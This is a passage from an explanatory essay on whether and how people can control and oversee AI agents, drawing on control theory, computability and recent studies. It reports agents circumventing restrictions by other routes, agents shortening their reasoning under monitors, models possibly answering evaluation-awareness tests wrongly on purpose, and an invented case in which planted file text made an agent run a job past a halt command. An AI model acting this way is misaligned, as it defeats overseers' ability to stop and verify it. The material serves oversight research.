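Refusing a plan is different, because the bank then sends nothing, whatever mistake the plan contains. A reviewer who can only say yes or no can therefore stop all eight kinds of bad plan but can't produce a good one. Refusal is enough if doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for a payment but not for a moving car. Chin and colleagues use "requisite variety" more broadly, to include how often a controller can intervene and whether its decisions use all the power it has.

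The data-rate theorem, which control theorists proved around 2000, sets a minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to stabilize an unstable system. An example is the variable that doubles at each step, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), this time without a limit on the input u. If the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of width 1, that interval has width 2 after one step, because the input can shift it but not shrink it. A one-bit message indicating which half x is in brings the width back to 1. One bit per step therefore keeps the uncertainty from growing, but reducing it takes more than one bit per step.

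For a linear system in general, the required rate is more than

the sum of log₂|λ|, over every λ with |λ| > 1

bits per step. Each λ is an eigenvalue of A, a factor by which the system multiplies part of its state at every step. No choice of control rule can get around this limit.

Suppose the controller depends on a reviewer who answers yes or no once every ten steps. The reviewer supplies at most 0.1 bits per step. Over ten steps, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1,024, and the answer only halves it. The reviewer could keep up only with a system whose errors grow by less than about 7 percent per step, since 2^0.1 is about 1.07. Predictable answers carry even less information, averaging only 0.08 bits each if 99 percent of them are yes.

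Nobody knows of any such growth rate for AI agents, so this calculation only illustrates the problem. Many of an agent's mistakes, such as a wrong date in a report, don't grow at all. But a wrong assumption in the first hour of a software project may affect everything the agent builds on it.

The theorem also assumes that the system keeps moving while the controller waits for the next message. If an agent instead pauses for every answer, its errors don't grow during the wait, so even a slow reviewer can keep up with it. But pausing slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, sessions of its model Claude spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for people. A company that competes on speed has a strong reason to shorten that wait, and the easiest way is to ask people less often.

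### AI assistants for overseers

An AI assistant can read far more than a person can, and there is evidence that its help improves decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes medical reviews from 2026 in which doctors with language models did better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis, though results varied and many of the studies had a considerable risk of bias. In a randomized trial that year, doctors who used AI for a first or second opinion did better than those with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

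Hossain and colleagues' results raise a similar question about whether reviewers make an automatic monitor safer. Their last display relies on a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. In a separate test without people, this monitor detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When it blocked actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43 to 5 percent, with a small loss of harmless work. Reviewers who received correct descriptions of the consequences still approved 24 percent of unsafe requests. The tests used different cases, but a person who can overrule such a monitor may well let through more unsafe actions than the monitor would alone. People are still needed to decide what the monitor should forbid and to judge cases that its rules don't cover.

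An assistant that only summarizes doesn't widen the channel, because the reviewer still answers with a single bit, although a better-informed one. An assistant that corrects the agent at every step can supply far more than 0.1 bits per step, but most of those bits come from the assistant's judgment, and the person then oversees the assistant instead of the agent.

This makes the reviewer dependent on the assistant in a new way, because a violation that the monitor misses doesn't appear in its description of the consequences. If the monitor detects 89 percent of violations and reviewers refuse 76 percent of those, together they stop only about 68 percent, plus whatever the reviewers notice without help. A convincing explanation can make this worse. *AI Consilium* describes a study in which doctors agreed more often with a diagnosis when a language model had explained it, even though the explanations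 contained a fair number of errors.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the requests that reviewers receive and counting how many they catch under their normal workload. The planted errors should include some that the assistant misses or explains wrongly. Otherwise, a reviewer who just follows the assistant could catch 29 out of 29 and seem to pass the test for C2. The paper also suggests leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the rest.

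## The argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Stop commands, gates, filters and human reviewers all fail some of the time. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) argues that engineers cannot, even in principle, make those failures rare enough for the most advanced systems. He considers a worst case, an AI system that is more intelligent than people and keeps improving itself. He accepts that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable.

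### Four ways to obey "Please stop the car!"

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when a passenger tells it to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | literal obedience is unsafe, and some orders contradict themselves |
| Implicit | stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | it trades some control for some safety and guarantees neither |
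| Aligned | guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop | the same, with more left to the car's judgment |
| Delegated | stops at a gym without any order, because a workout would do the passenger good | the car is in charge |

The car's judgment gradually replaces the passenger's from the top of the table to the bottom. People who keep control can give harmful orders, and a system that refuses those orders is to that extent no longer under their control. Yampolskiy concludes that people can be protected or respected, but not both. He applies this even to the proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. People today might reject the wishes of these improved versions of themselves, and the system would act on those wishes anyway.

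He also offers a short proof against explicit control. If someone gives the order "Disobey!", the system violates the order whether it obeys or not. The proof is valid, but it establishes very little, because no system can carry out a contradictory order and an order like "stop" isn't contradictory.

The trade-off between safety and control is a better argument, though its force depends on how much control people lose. A car that takes 20 seconds to reach the shoulder is less literally obedient than one that brakes immediately, but it still halts in a safe state, as Article 14 requires. Yampolskiy demands 100 percent certainty of both safety and control because, he argues, partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. That is a good reason to want certainty, but it doesn't show that people without certainty have no control.

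Yampolskiy borrows a theorem from control theory by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which says that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. He argues that people can't model a superintelligent system, so they can't regulate it. But the delivery robot's safety filter needs a model of the robot and the wall, not of the policy that steers the robot. The argument is stronger for a system that can act in ways its overseers never thought to model.

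Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on those who say that control is possible, and notes that nobody has proved it. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to build, since aircraft makers also have to show that their designs are safe. But he also concludes that no controllable design exists, and the lack of a proof that control is possible can't establish that. He himself quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

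### From halting to harm

The mathematical part of the case comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a program can answer. It starts with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a checker could do this for every program and input. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of another program and asks the checker whether that program stops when given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D reads its own text, the checker's answer is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

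Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program does harm. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then wipes a hospital's records. The new program does harm exactly when T halts, so the checker could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

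Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can solve the containment problem for a superintelligent machine. They assume that the machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. To contain it, a control strategy must block its actions when they would harm people and allow them otherwise. This requires an algorithm that can tell whether any given program would cause harm, and they conclude that no such algorithm can exist.

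Alfonseca and colleagues define containment strictly. A strategy that blocks everything prevents all harm but doesn't count, because it also blocks harmless actions. A strategy that refuses whenever it is in doubt fails for the same reason. The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and never mistakes harmful actions for harmless ones or vice versa. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that a practical checker could, at best, have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. The text of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, states that "no single algorithm" can solve the problem, but the title leaves out this qualification.

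### One program at a time

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Researchers have also proved that a particular operating system implements its specification correctly. Although a superintelligent machine might be able to run any program, its designers could build it not to.

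Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Turing machines, which are very simple model computers. Among those with five internal states, they counted about 40 that researchers believed, but could not prove, would never stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the question for all 181,385,789 five-state machines that needed checking, with a computer-checked proof. Among those that stop, the longest run takes 47,176,870 steps. So it was possible, though difficult, to prove what those 40 machines do. The result also gives the pessimists some support, because it took decades and no single method can work for every number of states.

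Designers can often limit what an agent does without having to determine what its program computes. A gate that caps an agent's payments at $1,000 a day limits only one kind of harm, but it works whatever the program computes, even if the program never stops. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) explains that whether an action passes through a checked boundary is decidable by construction, while Rice's theorem applies to what the program behind the boundary computes.

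Another option is to accept only programs that pass a strict check, even though this rejects some safe ones. Verification tools such as Dafny work this way. According to *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), the programs they approve meet their specifications, provided the software the tools rely on is correct, but the tools can't approve every correct program. Type systems in programming languages similarly restrict how programmers can write so that a computer can check certain properties, according to *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026). *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems entirely from operations proved to be aligned, and requiring that the systems always halt. This works only if combining safe operations always gives a safe result, and a series of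 individually acceptable payments may not be safe as a whole.

Limiting the running time also makes harm decidable, because a checker can simulate the program until the limit. But the amount of computation can be enormous. If a program reads 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 10^30 cases, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years. A language model with a fixed window also has a finite number of possible inputs, but with 50,000 possible tokens and a window of only 1,000 tokens, that number has 4,699 digits.

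Control engineers work with the same kind of limit. A system with a few variables that follows different linear rules in different regions can simulate any computer program, so no procedure can decide, for every such system, whether its state ever enters a given region. Aviation authorities still certify aircraft by judging one design at a time, within stated limits on speed, altitude and load, and by relying on tests and safety margins as well as calculation. A manufacturer can also redesign a wing if the analysis of it is inconclusive.

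### Systems chosen for what they can do

AI developers could do the same, but they mostly choose designs for performance. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that these restrictions are unacceptable for machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) lists limits on what AI systems can express as one way to keep verification feasible, so a developer who wants provable safety may have to give up some capability.

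Yampolskiy estimates that safety researchers would have only about a 9 percent chance of building the first general AI, even if they were ten times as productive as everyone else. He bases this on the share of people at a leading machine learning conference who attend its safety workshop, which is about 1 percent. In the other 91 percent of cases, people would have to deal with what is in effect an arbitrary program. The estimate is very rough, and a model that a company trains to be useful and tests before release is not a random draw from all programs. Such a model can still be hard to check, though. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard even for networks without loops, so probably no method is fast for every such network.

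Filters have a related problem. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. Companies want filters to cost less to run than the models they guard, and the gap in computing power could grow with the most capable models. Ball and colleagues also prove that for some models, even a filter with more computing power than the model can't detect all harmful outputs. They say the models in these proofs are contrived, so the results are a reason for caution about relying on filters, but they don't measure how often filters fail. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no guardrail can withstand every adversarial prompt.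 Neither paper's results affect the $1,000 cap, because the gate works without interpreting the prompt.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a checker can in principle verify one fixed, finite system, though this may take impractically long. But he proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He argues that using a second AI as the supervisor would not solve the problem, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would need a supervisor too.

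This result is also about one procedure for all systems. A developer could allow a system to change itself only when a simple checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe. The checker would reject some safe changes, and the system would improve more slowly. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, and he doesn't claim that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. In practice, a developer whose competitors skip the proofs may feel pressure to skip them too.

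In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) accept that advanced AI cannot be controlled and propose that many AI systems with different aims should keep one another in check. They argue that the chance of all the systems turning harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. For ten independent systems with a 10 percent chance each, it would be one in 10 billion. But systems that learn from similar data are unlikely to be independent, and even if they were, the chance that at least one of the ten turns harmful would be 65 percent.

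### Control for a thousand years

Some researchers treat the impossibility of control as its own research field, called fundamental controllability limits. Ellen writes in *Fundamental Controllability Limits* that researchers in the field aim to verify theoretical limits on controlling any artificial general intelligence (AGI), models of how such a system could become uncontrollable, and proofs that long-term AGI safety is impossible. Ellen defines control much as a control theorist might, saying that A controls B if A can influence B so as to reach the states A wants. Ellen defines safety as conditions on Earth staying within the range people need to survive.

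The argument also depends heavily on its other definitions. AGI, in Ellen's sense, can always modify itself, and it is undecidable whether its builders fully determined its aims. "Long term" means forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. A safeguard with a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, and if that yearly chance never falls, it will almost certainly fail eventually. The same is true of a dam, but people keep dams safe by inspecting and repairing them, so the important question for AI is whether people could still make repairs after a failure.

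### The order of the quantifiers

For every checker, there is a program on which it gives a wrong answer or none at all. This result from computability theory does not show that there is an AI system on which every checker fails. For a single program and input, that is impossible. The program either does harm or doesn't, so either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is right about it, even though both are useless.

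An overseer needs a justified answer, and there are limits here too. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar limit in its title. Neither result implies that a system worth building must be one of the cases a verifier cannot certify.

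Yampolskiy claims that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Anthony Aguirre's paper "Control Inversion" warns that increasingly capable AI will absorb power from people instead of giving it to them, according to Clark's (2025) summary in *Import AI 435*. Both claims are forecasts, and no theorem about halting settles them, because they depend on what developers build and how those systems behave.

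*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of properties that could lead to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the weaknesses in the evidence came from artificial test settings that may not resemble real use. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, so parts of the assessment are out of date. For example, it tentatively concluded that models lacked situational awareness, but a model in one of AISI's later tests nearly always considered whether it was being evaluated. Uuk and colleagues add that their assessment doesn't refute the theoretical arguments, which concern systems more capable than any tested so far.

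The claim that nobody can have complete control is mostly a matter of definition. If control means that a system carries out every possible order without any risk, then people don't control cars or elevators either. Yampolskiy writes that open-ended decision making and control are incompatible "by definition", so no experiment could refute the claim. Yet he also says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. He suggests replacing a single all-powerful system with a collection of narrow ones that are easier to control, which makes sense only if control comes in degrees.

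## Which formal ideas carry over and what can be measured

If control comes in degrees, an inspector has to know which quantity to measure. In the nine cases so far, "state", "input" and "target" mean quite different things, as the table shows.

| Case | State | Who holds the input | What the overseer sees | Target | Time limit | Disturbances | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
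| ISO/IEC specification | a few operating modes | an authorized person or program | the current mode, logs | modes chosen as acceptable | "reasonable" | outside events that force a change of mode | stated; provable for a small diagram |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | undefined | the deployer's staff | outputs and anomalies | a halt in a safe state | none | foreseeable misuse | stated |
| Prompting | the text so far | anyone who can type | the reply or a score | a word or a range of scores | a number of tokens or turns | usually none | estimated; proved for one attention layer |
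| Monitoring | the text and the weights | whoever acts on the alarm | reasoning, actions, activations | a correct answer about misbehavior | before the harm is irreversible | hidden prompts, training that changes the reasoning | proved for the text, estimated for misbehavior |
| Gates on tool calls | the events so far | the gate | tool calls and labels | only permitted sequences | before each call takes effect | events nobody can block, planted instructions | proved for a given list of events |
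| Safety filters | position and speed, or activations | the filter | sensor readings or a classifier's score | no harm while the system runs | while there is room to stop | pedestrians, users' messages | proved for known physics, estimated for text |
| Stop commands | the agent's task and progress | the operator | the agent's reply, or the end of its output | no further action | 35 seconds in OpenAI's system | fake requests, the agent's own incentives | proved for simple agents, estimated for real ones |
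| Drivers and reviewers | the car, or the action awaiting approval | the driver or reviewer | the road or a display | no harm | seconds for drivers, rarely stated for reviewers | faults, hidden instructions | estimated from samples of people |
| Impossibility arguments | that of any program | any possible checker | the program and its input | no harm and no needless refusal | none | anything | proved for all programs at once, a forecast for real systems |

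The useful proofs mostly cover things people wrote down or can measure, such as a list of events or a robot's braking. When a system's state is text, nearly every figure that would help an overseer is an estimate.

### Ideas that carry over, and two that mostly don't

The reachable set carries over because it is defined only by inputs and results. An inspector can try inputs on a chatbot without knowing any equations. The guarantee is then statistical and depends on which inputs the inspector tried. Amo Alonso and Pavone want regulators to use certificates of this kind alongside benchmarks, because a developer can train a model to do well on a fixed set of questions. The bounds of Cheng and colleagues apply only to the distribution of prompts the inspector picks, so Amo Alonso and Pavone go too far when they write that such a certificate holds independently of any particular distribution.

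Recoverable sets carry over if somebody can define harm and bound the disturbances. Both are possible for a delivery robot or a bank balance, but a chatbot's guarantee is only as good as the classifier used in place of a definition of harm. Blocking events carries over best, since a gate can refuse a payment without any model of the neural network that requested it, though the guarantee covers only the events on the gate's list.

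Rank tests mostly don't carry over because they need fixed matrices and states that can be added and scaled, and conversations can't be added or scaled. State-space models such as Mamba are a partial exception. Nosrati and colleagues describe a variant, sparse Mamba, whose matrices have a form that always passes the controllability test. With two variables, the form is A = [[0,1],[−a,−b]] and B = [0;1]. Then AB = [1;−b], which is linearly independent of B for any a and b. A layer with these fixed matrices can reach every internal state if its input can take any value, but a language model's input comes from a finite vocabulary. The survey reports better text prediction and more efficient training, which are good reasons to build such a model but not evidence that anyone can oversee it.

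Control engineers also rely on the separation principle, which lets them design the observer and the controller separately. For the cart with a position sensor, let e be the error in the observer's estimate of the state. It follows

e(t+1) = (A − LC)e(t)

where L sets how strongly the observer reacts to a wrong prediction. The input u has dropped out, so the controller can't make the estimate worse. With L = [2;1], the error is zero after two steps. The feedback rule that stops a cart with a known state in two steps then stops any cart within four.

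In a language model, the overseer's choices do affect the readings, as OpenAI's agents showed when they reasoned more briefly under a monitor. Testers therefore have to measure a monitor's error rate while the controls that depend on it are running. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe how controls can also interfere with one another. Engineers have designed the methods for steering activations, the writing of a reply and whole dialogues separately, so a new prompt may change another method's target.

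### Where the analogy breaks down

Control theorists start by defining a system's state, but nobody has settled what the state of an AI system is. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe four states for a language model: a layer's running memory of the tokens, the activations, the partly written reply and the context of the whole exchange. An agent's context also depends on files, websites and other people, which the overseer can influence but can't fully read or set. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider intervening on the context a last line of defense, because the model has already finished computing its action by the time a person responds.

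The choice of state matters less if the overseer needs only part of it. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) recalls test pilots who disliked an autopilot that had separated the joystick from the control surfaces, because they could no longer feel what the aircraft was doing. Gopinath proposed moving the joystick according to an estimate of the aircraft's state, with a switch that returned control to the pilot. Gopinath argues that AI oversight similarly needs an estimate of enough of the state to support the interventions people may have to make, with adequate limits on its uncertainty.

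One update can change a model's behavior throughout, whereas an aircraft's equations stay much the same from one flight to the next. Gopinath would attach a version to each guarantee, covering the model, the assumptions and the rules in force. A new rule can't erase an old violation, and a new version has to take over unfinished obligations, such as a refund that the previous version promised a customer.

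A cart also doesn't react to having its speed measured, whereas a language model may reason about its evaluators. Game theory can describe a system with its own aims, but only after someone specifies them.

The target can be just as hard to specify. Gopinath sets two limits:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

L_system contains everything the system can do, L_max everything it may do, and L_min everything it must be able to do. Without L_min, a system that refuses every task would meet the specification. For a payment agent, a bank could exclude unapproved payments from L_max and put the payment of approved invoices into L_min, but nobody can write such lists for a requirement like "treat applicants fairly".

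### Perrier's case for control theory

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, even where parts of a system are hard to formalize. Much current research consists of observations about particular models, and these observations are hard to generalize. Perrier also sees too little work on how controls at different levels affect one another, and proposes a ten-layer stack to organize this work.

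| Layer | Example of a control |
|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | adjusting the voltage and speed of chips |
| 2. System software | limiting access to memory and files |
| 3. AI framework | capping very large training updates |
| 4. Model architecture | removing unimportant connections |
| 5. Training process | choosing the data and the objective |
| 6. Behavioral output | filtering replies |
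| 7. Interpretability and explanation | editing internal components |
| 8. Preference and reward | training on human feedback |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | setting rules for how agents interact |
| 10. Societal impact | passing laws and auditing systems |

The stack can help people find conflicts between layers, such as bad training data at layer 5 that can undermine a filter at layer 6. But most of the entries describe what engineers and governments already do, and the list doesn't provide the missing equations.

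Perrier does give equations for a toy model of layers 5 and 6:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t), y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the update the developer chooses, and y is a single score for a behavior such as toxicity. The terms ξ and v are random noise, and c contains the effect of each weight on the score. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings, estimates the weights from the score. A feedback rule then uses that estimate to choose the next update. Perrier invokes the separation principle to conclude that this combination minimizes the expected cost.

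However, the toy model fails control theory's test for observability. Its matrix A leaves the weights unchanged, so every row of the observability matrix is the same cᵀ, and the rank is 1 however many weights there are. With two weights and y = w₁ + w₂, the weights (3, −3) and (0, 0) both give a score of zero without noise. The difference between the two weights never affects the score and doesn't fade over time. If noise adds a variance of 0.01 to each weight at every step, the filter's error variance for this difference grows by 0.02 per step and is at least 20 after 1,000 steps. The filter therefore never reaches the steady state that Perrier's formulas assume, except in special cases such as a model with one weight.

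The score itself is still easy to control. A developer could hold toxicity at its target while the rest of the model changes, much as a bank can keep its refusal rate constant while refusing different applicants.

Critics also object that such models require information nobody has. The toy model takes c as given, although learning how weights affect behavior is the hard part. Its cost formula includes the desired weights, and a developer who knew those could just install them. The developer can, however, read every current weight from disk.

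The same objection applies to *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. It compares classic alignment theory, which emphasizes loading exactly the right values in advance, to space navigation without feedback. Navigators do correct their course, but they know the physics of spaceflight and can measure the spacecraft's position. Nobody has comparable equations for how an AI system's values change as it improves itself.

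Perrier answers that stochastic control is designed for uncertain systems. It aims for limits that hold with high probability, and even an approximate model can provide useful ones. This answers only part of the objection, because stochastic control usually starts from known probabilities. An engineer who knows that 99 percent of gusts move a drone by less than a meter can leave a meter of clearance, but nobody knows how likely it is that next month's users will find a new way to mislead a model.

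Some newer methods do learn unknown equations from data. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and Wu, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a margin for the next one. If an engineer records 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest as the margin, the next error has at least a 95 percent chance of falling within it, provided it arises in the same way as the others. The method then checks whether the system remains safe for all errors within the margins. In tests across seven settings, including drone control and lane following, its controllers had the strongest provable guarantees and still performed well.

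*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) and *Safety-Constrained Optimal Control and Hamiltonian-Gradient Learning for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) also start from unknown equations, but both assume that engineers can measure the full state and already have the safety constraints. Perrier is therefore right that control theory can still apply when the equations are unknown, but it is much harder to apply when the state is unknown or the target is undefined.

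### How far the work on language models has come

In their survey of control theory and language models, Nosrati and colleagues conclude that "true control with enforceable hard constraints and verifiable guarantees remains largely unrealized". Most steering methods push a model in a promising direction but don't ensure that its output meets a constraint.

One method, linear semantic control (LiSeCo), trains a probe at each layer to measure a quality such as toxicity, then makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's reading into an allowed range. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and the reading is 3 times the first number plus 4 times the second, which gives 10. If the reading must not exceed 5, the smallest correction is (−0.6, −0.8), which changes the activations to (1.4, 0.2) and the reading to exactly 5.

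The arithmetic guarantees the probe's reading, but the reply can still be harmful because the probe can be wrong. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that the same kind of correction slowed a simulated robot without reducing its success rate. That result is easier to trust because anyone can check the robot's speed.

Nosrati and colleagues list safety over long conversations as unsolved, along with the question of when and how strongly to intervene. They also point out that existing results on controllability are mostly theoretical and don't cover chain-of-thought reasoning, so they leave out much of what current models do.

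### A form for testable claims

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, try to measure control over agents directly. They call a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful without them. Their benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 high-risk tasks, each with a restriction or other control condition. An agent called OpenClaw, running on the older model GPT-5.2, continued the restricted behavior in 63 percent of tasks. Two sets of added safety skills lowered this to 58 and 59 percent. In tasks about gathering information on internal systems, the rate stayed at 90 percent or higher. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same goal by another route.

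These rates are high, but it is hard to tell what they measure. Li and colleagues generated the candidate tasks with jailbreak and other adversarial prompts, so an agent can score well by refusing harmful requests, even if it would ignore a stop order during legitimate work. They sort the results by type of risk and report no separate rate for stop commands and no time limit. They also give no figure for ordinary tasks, although the definition requires the agent to remain useful.

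A testable claim needs more parts. It could take this form:

*A named overseer, with stated inputs and outputs, can bring a stated version of the system from stated starting conditions into a target set within time T, despite stated disturbances, with probability at least p. The evidence supports this with confidence c.*

Unlike in formal controllability, the overseer follows one procedure for all starting states, because an engineer on night duty can't work out the right input for each. Here p is the minimum probability that the procedure works, and c is how confident the tests allow us to be in that minimum. For example, 59 successful stops in a row support p = 95 percent with c = 95 percent. Both figures depend on how the testers choose their cases, so the claim has to state how they were chosen. Gopinath likewise requires a stated probability model and risk threshold for any probabilistic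 guarantee.

### A coding agent with invented numbers

Suppose a bank uses a coding agent to maintain its loan software. All the numbers in this example are invented. The overseer is the engineer on duty, who sees a monitor's alerts and can halt the agent or undo its changes. Testers start each test at a randomly chosen moment in an ordinary work session, covering both busy and quiet times. The disturbances are full queues, the loss of one server and misleading text in the files the agent reads. Each statistical result has a confidence level of 95 percent.

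| Test | Claim | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | no tool call later than 10 seconds after the command, in at least 99% of cases | 1 failure in 600 | at least 99.2%; the claim passes |
| Rollback | code and database restored within 15 minutes, in at least 95% of cases | 2 failures in 120 | at least 94.8%; the claim narrowly fails |
| Detection | a stop order within 20 minutes of an unauthorized change, in at least 80% of cases | 88 of 100 planted changes caught | at least 81%; the claim passes |
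| Side effects | a halt leaves a half-finished change in at most 1% of cases | 0 in 600 halts | at most 0.5%; the claim passes |
| Outsiders' inputs | no planted text can keep the agent's work running after a halt | two experts find one way in 80 hours | the claim fails |

In the halting test, the testers leave out sessions that would have ended within ten seconds anyway, because these would count as successes even if the attempt to halt them had no effect.

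The bank should set the number of rollback attempts in advance, because testers who stop as soon as the result looks good will pass too many systems. The rollback claim would have passed with two failures in 124 attempts, so the bank may be tempted to run four more. The detection result also needs a limit on false alarms, and it covers only the kinds of change that someone thought to plant.

The experts found that text hidden in a file could make the agent schedule a job that ran after the halt. After fixing the problem, the bank can report how long skilled people searched for another way around the halt and what access they had. Neither the original finding nor an unsuccessful search can be turned into a failure rate, because attackers don't choose their methods at random.

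The bank cares most about whether its staff notice a harmful change and stop it in time. If detection fails in at most 19 percent of cases and halting in at most 0.8 percent, one or both fail in at most about 20 percent. This combined limit holds with only 90 percent confidence, because each of the two limits has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low. The calculation assumes that halts work as well during misbehavior as in ordinary sessions.

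Some of these results remain valid after an update. If the halt cuts off the model's output from outside, the halting result still holds after a change of model, but not after a change in the surrounding software. The bank has to repeat the detection test and the experts' search whenever the model changes, and recheck side effects if the agent's way of working changes. It should also count failed attempts. An agent just below a threshold has up to a 5 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. If a developer tests 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes can reach 51 percent.

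### When a good result misleads

An agent can pass a test without being controllable if its developer trained it on the same cases, deliberately or not. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on test cases that may have been in its training data. This evaluator can be accurate only if a small number of distinct cases make up nearly all use. A control panel with four modes and five commands has 20 combinations, so a tester can try them all, and an agent that has memorized the right response to each will also respond correctly in use. Conversations rarely repeat like this. The paper also considers evaluators who can ask the model further questions, and relates their task to methods that correct a program's errors by comparing its answers to several inputs.

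Tests can also mislead because a model behaves differently in real use. Suppose a harmful behavior depends on a feature that occurs in one test prompt in 100,000 but in one real prompt in ten. A test with 1,000 prompts then has only about a 1 percent chance of including the feature. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that, with gaps of this kind, testing from the outside provides little information about the risk in real use. This can happen without deception, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car that had too few tests in snow.

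Testers can check how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a set of 400 items, half from each setting, for models to classify. A model that guessed would get about 50 percent right, and rarely more than 55. But a low score doesn't prove that a model can't recognize tests, because it could answer wrongly on purpose.

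Running some of the tests during real use would be better. The bank could halt its working agent at random moments every month and plant harmless faults in its ordinary tasks, so that a drill looks like normal work. This would take some work, and the bank couldn't safely plant a dangerous change in live software. An external halt is easier to test because it works the same way whether or not the model detects signs of a drill.

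Some failures are too rare to measure with a practical number of drills. To show that a stop command fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. If there are two stop mechanisms that fail independently, about 950 successful attempts with each could be enough, with a joint confidence of about 90 percent, because two failure rates of 1 in 316 multiply to 1 in 100,000. But if one attempt in 10,000 coincides with a power cut that disables both mechanisms, the true failure rate is at least ten times the target, and 950 attempts will probably not include one of these power cuts. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes in the design as well as count failures.

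Current evaluators only partly handle these problems. Neither AISI's counts of cheating nor OpenAI's tests of its monitors give a failure rate for kinds of misbehavior nobody has seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current assessments of what models can do and how they tend to behave are unreliable. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

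A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine test results with an analysis of the design. Gopinath cautions that a formal certificate covers only the properties in its specification, and only under its stated assumptions. If the bank's safety case relies on two independent stop mechanisms, it should therefore state that they have separate power supplies and name the person who checks this.
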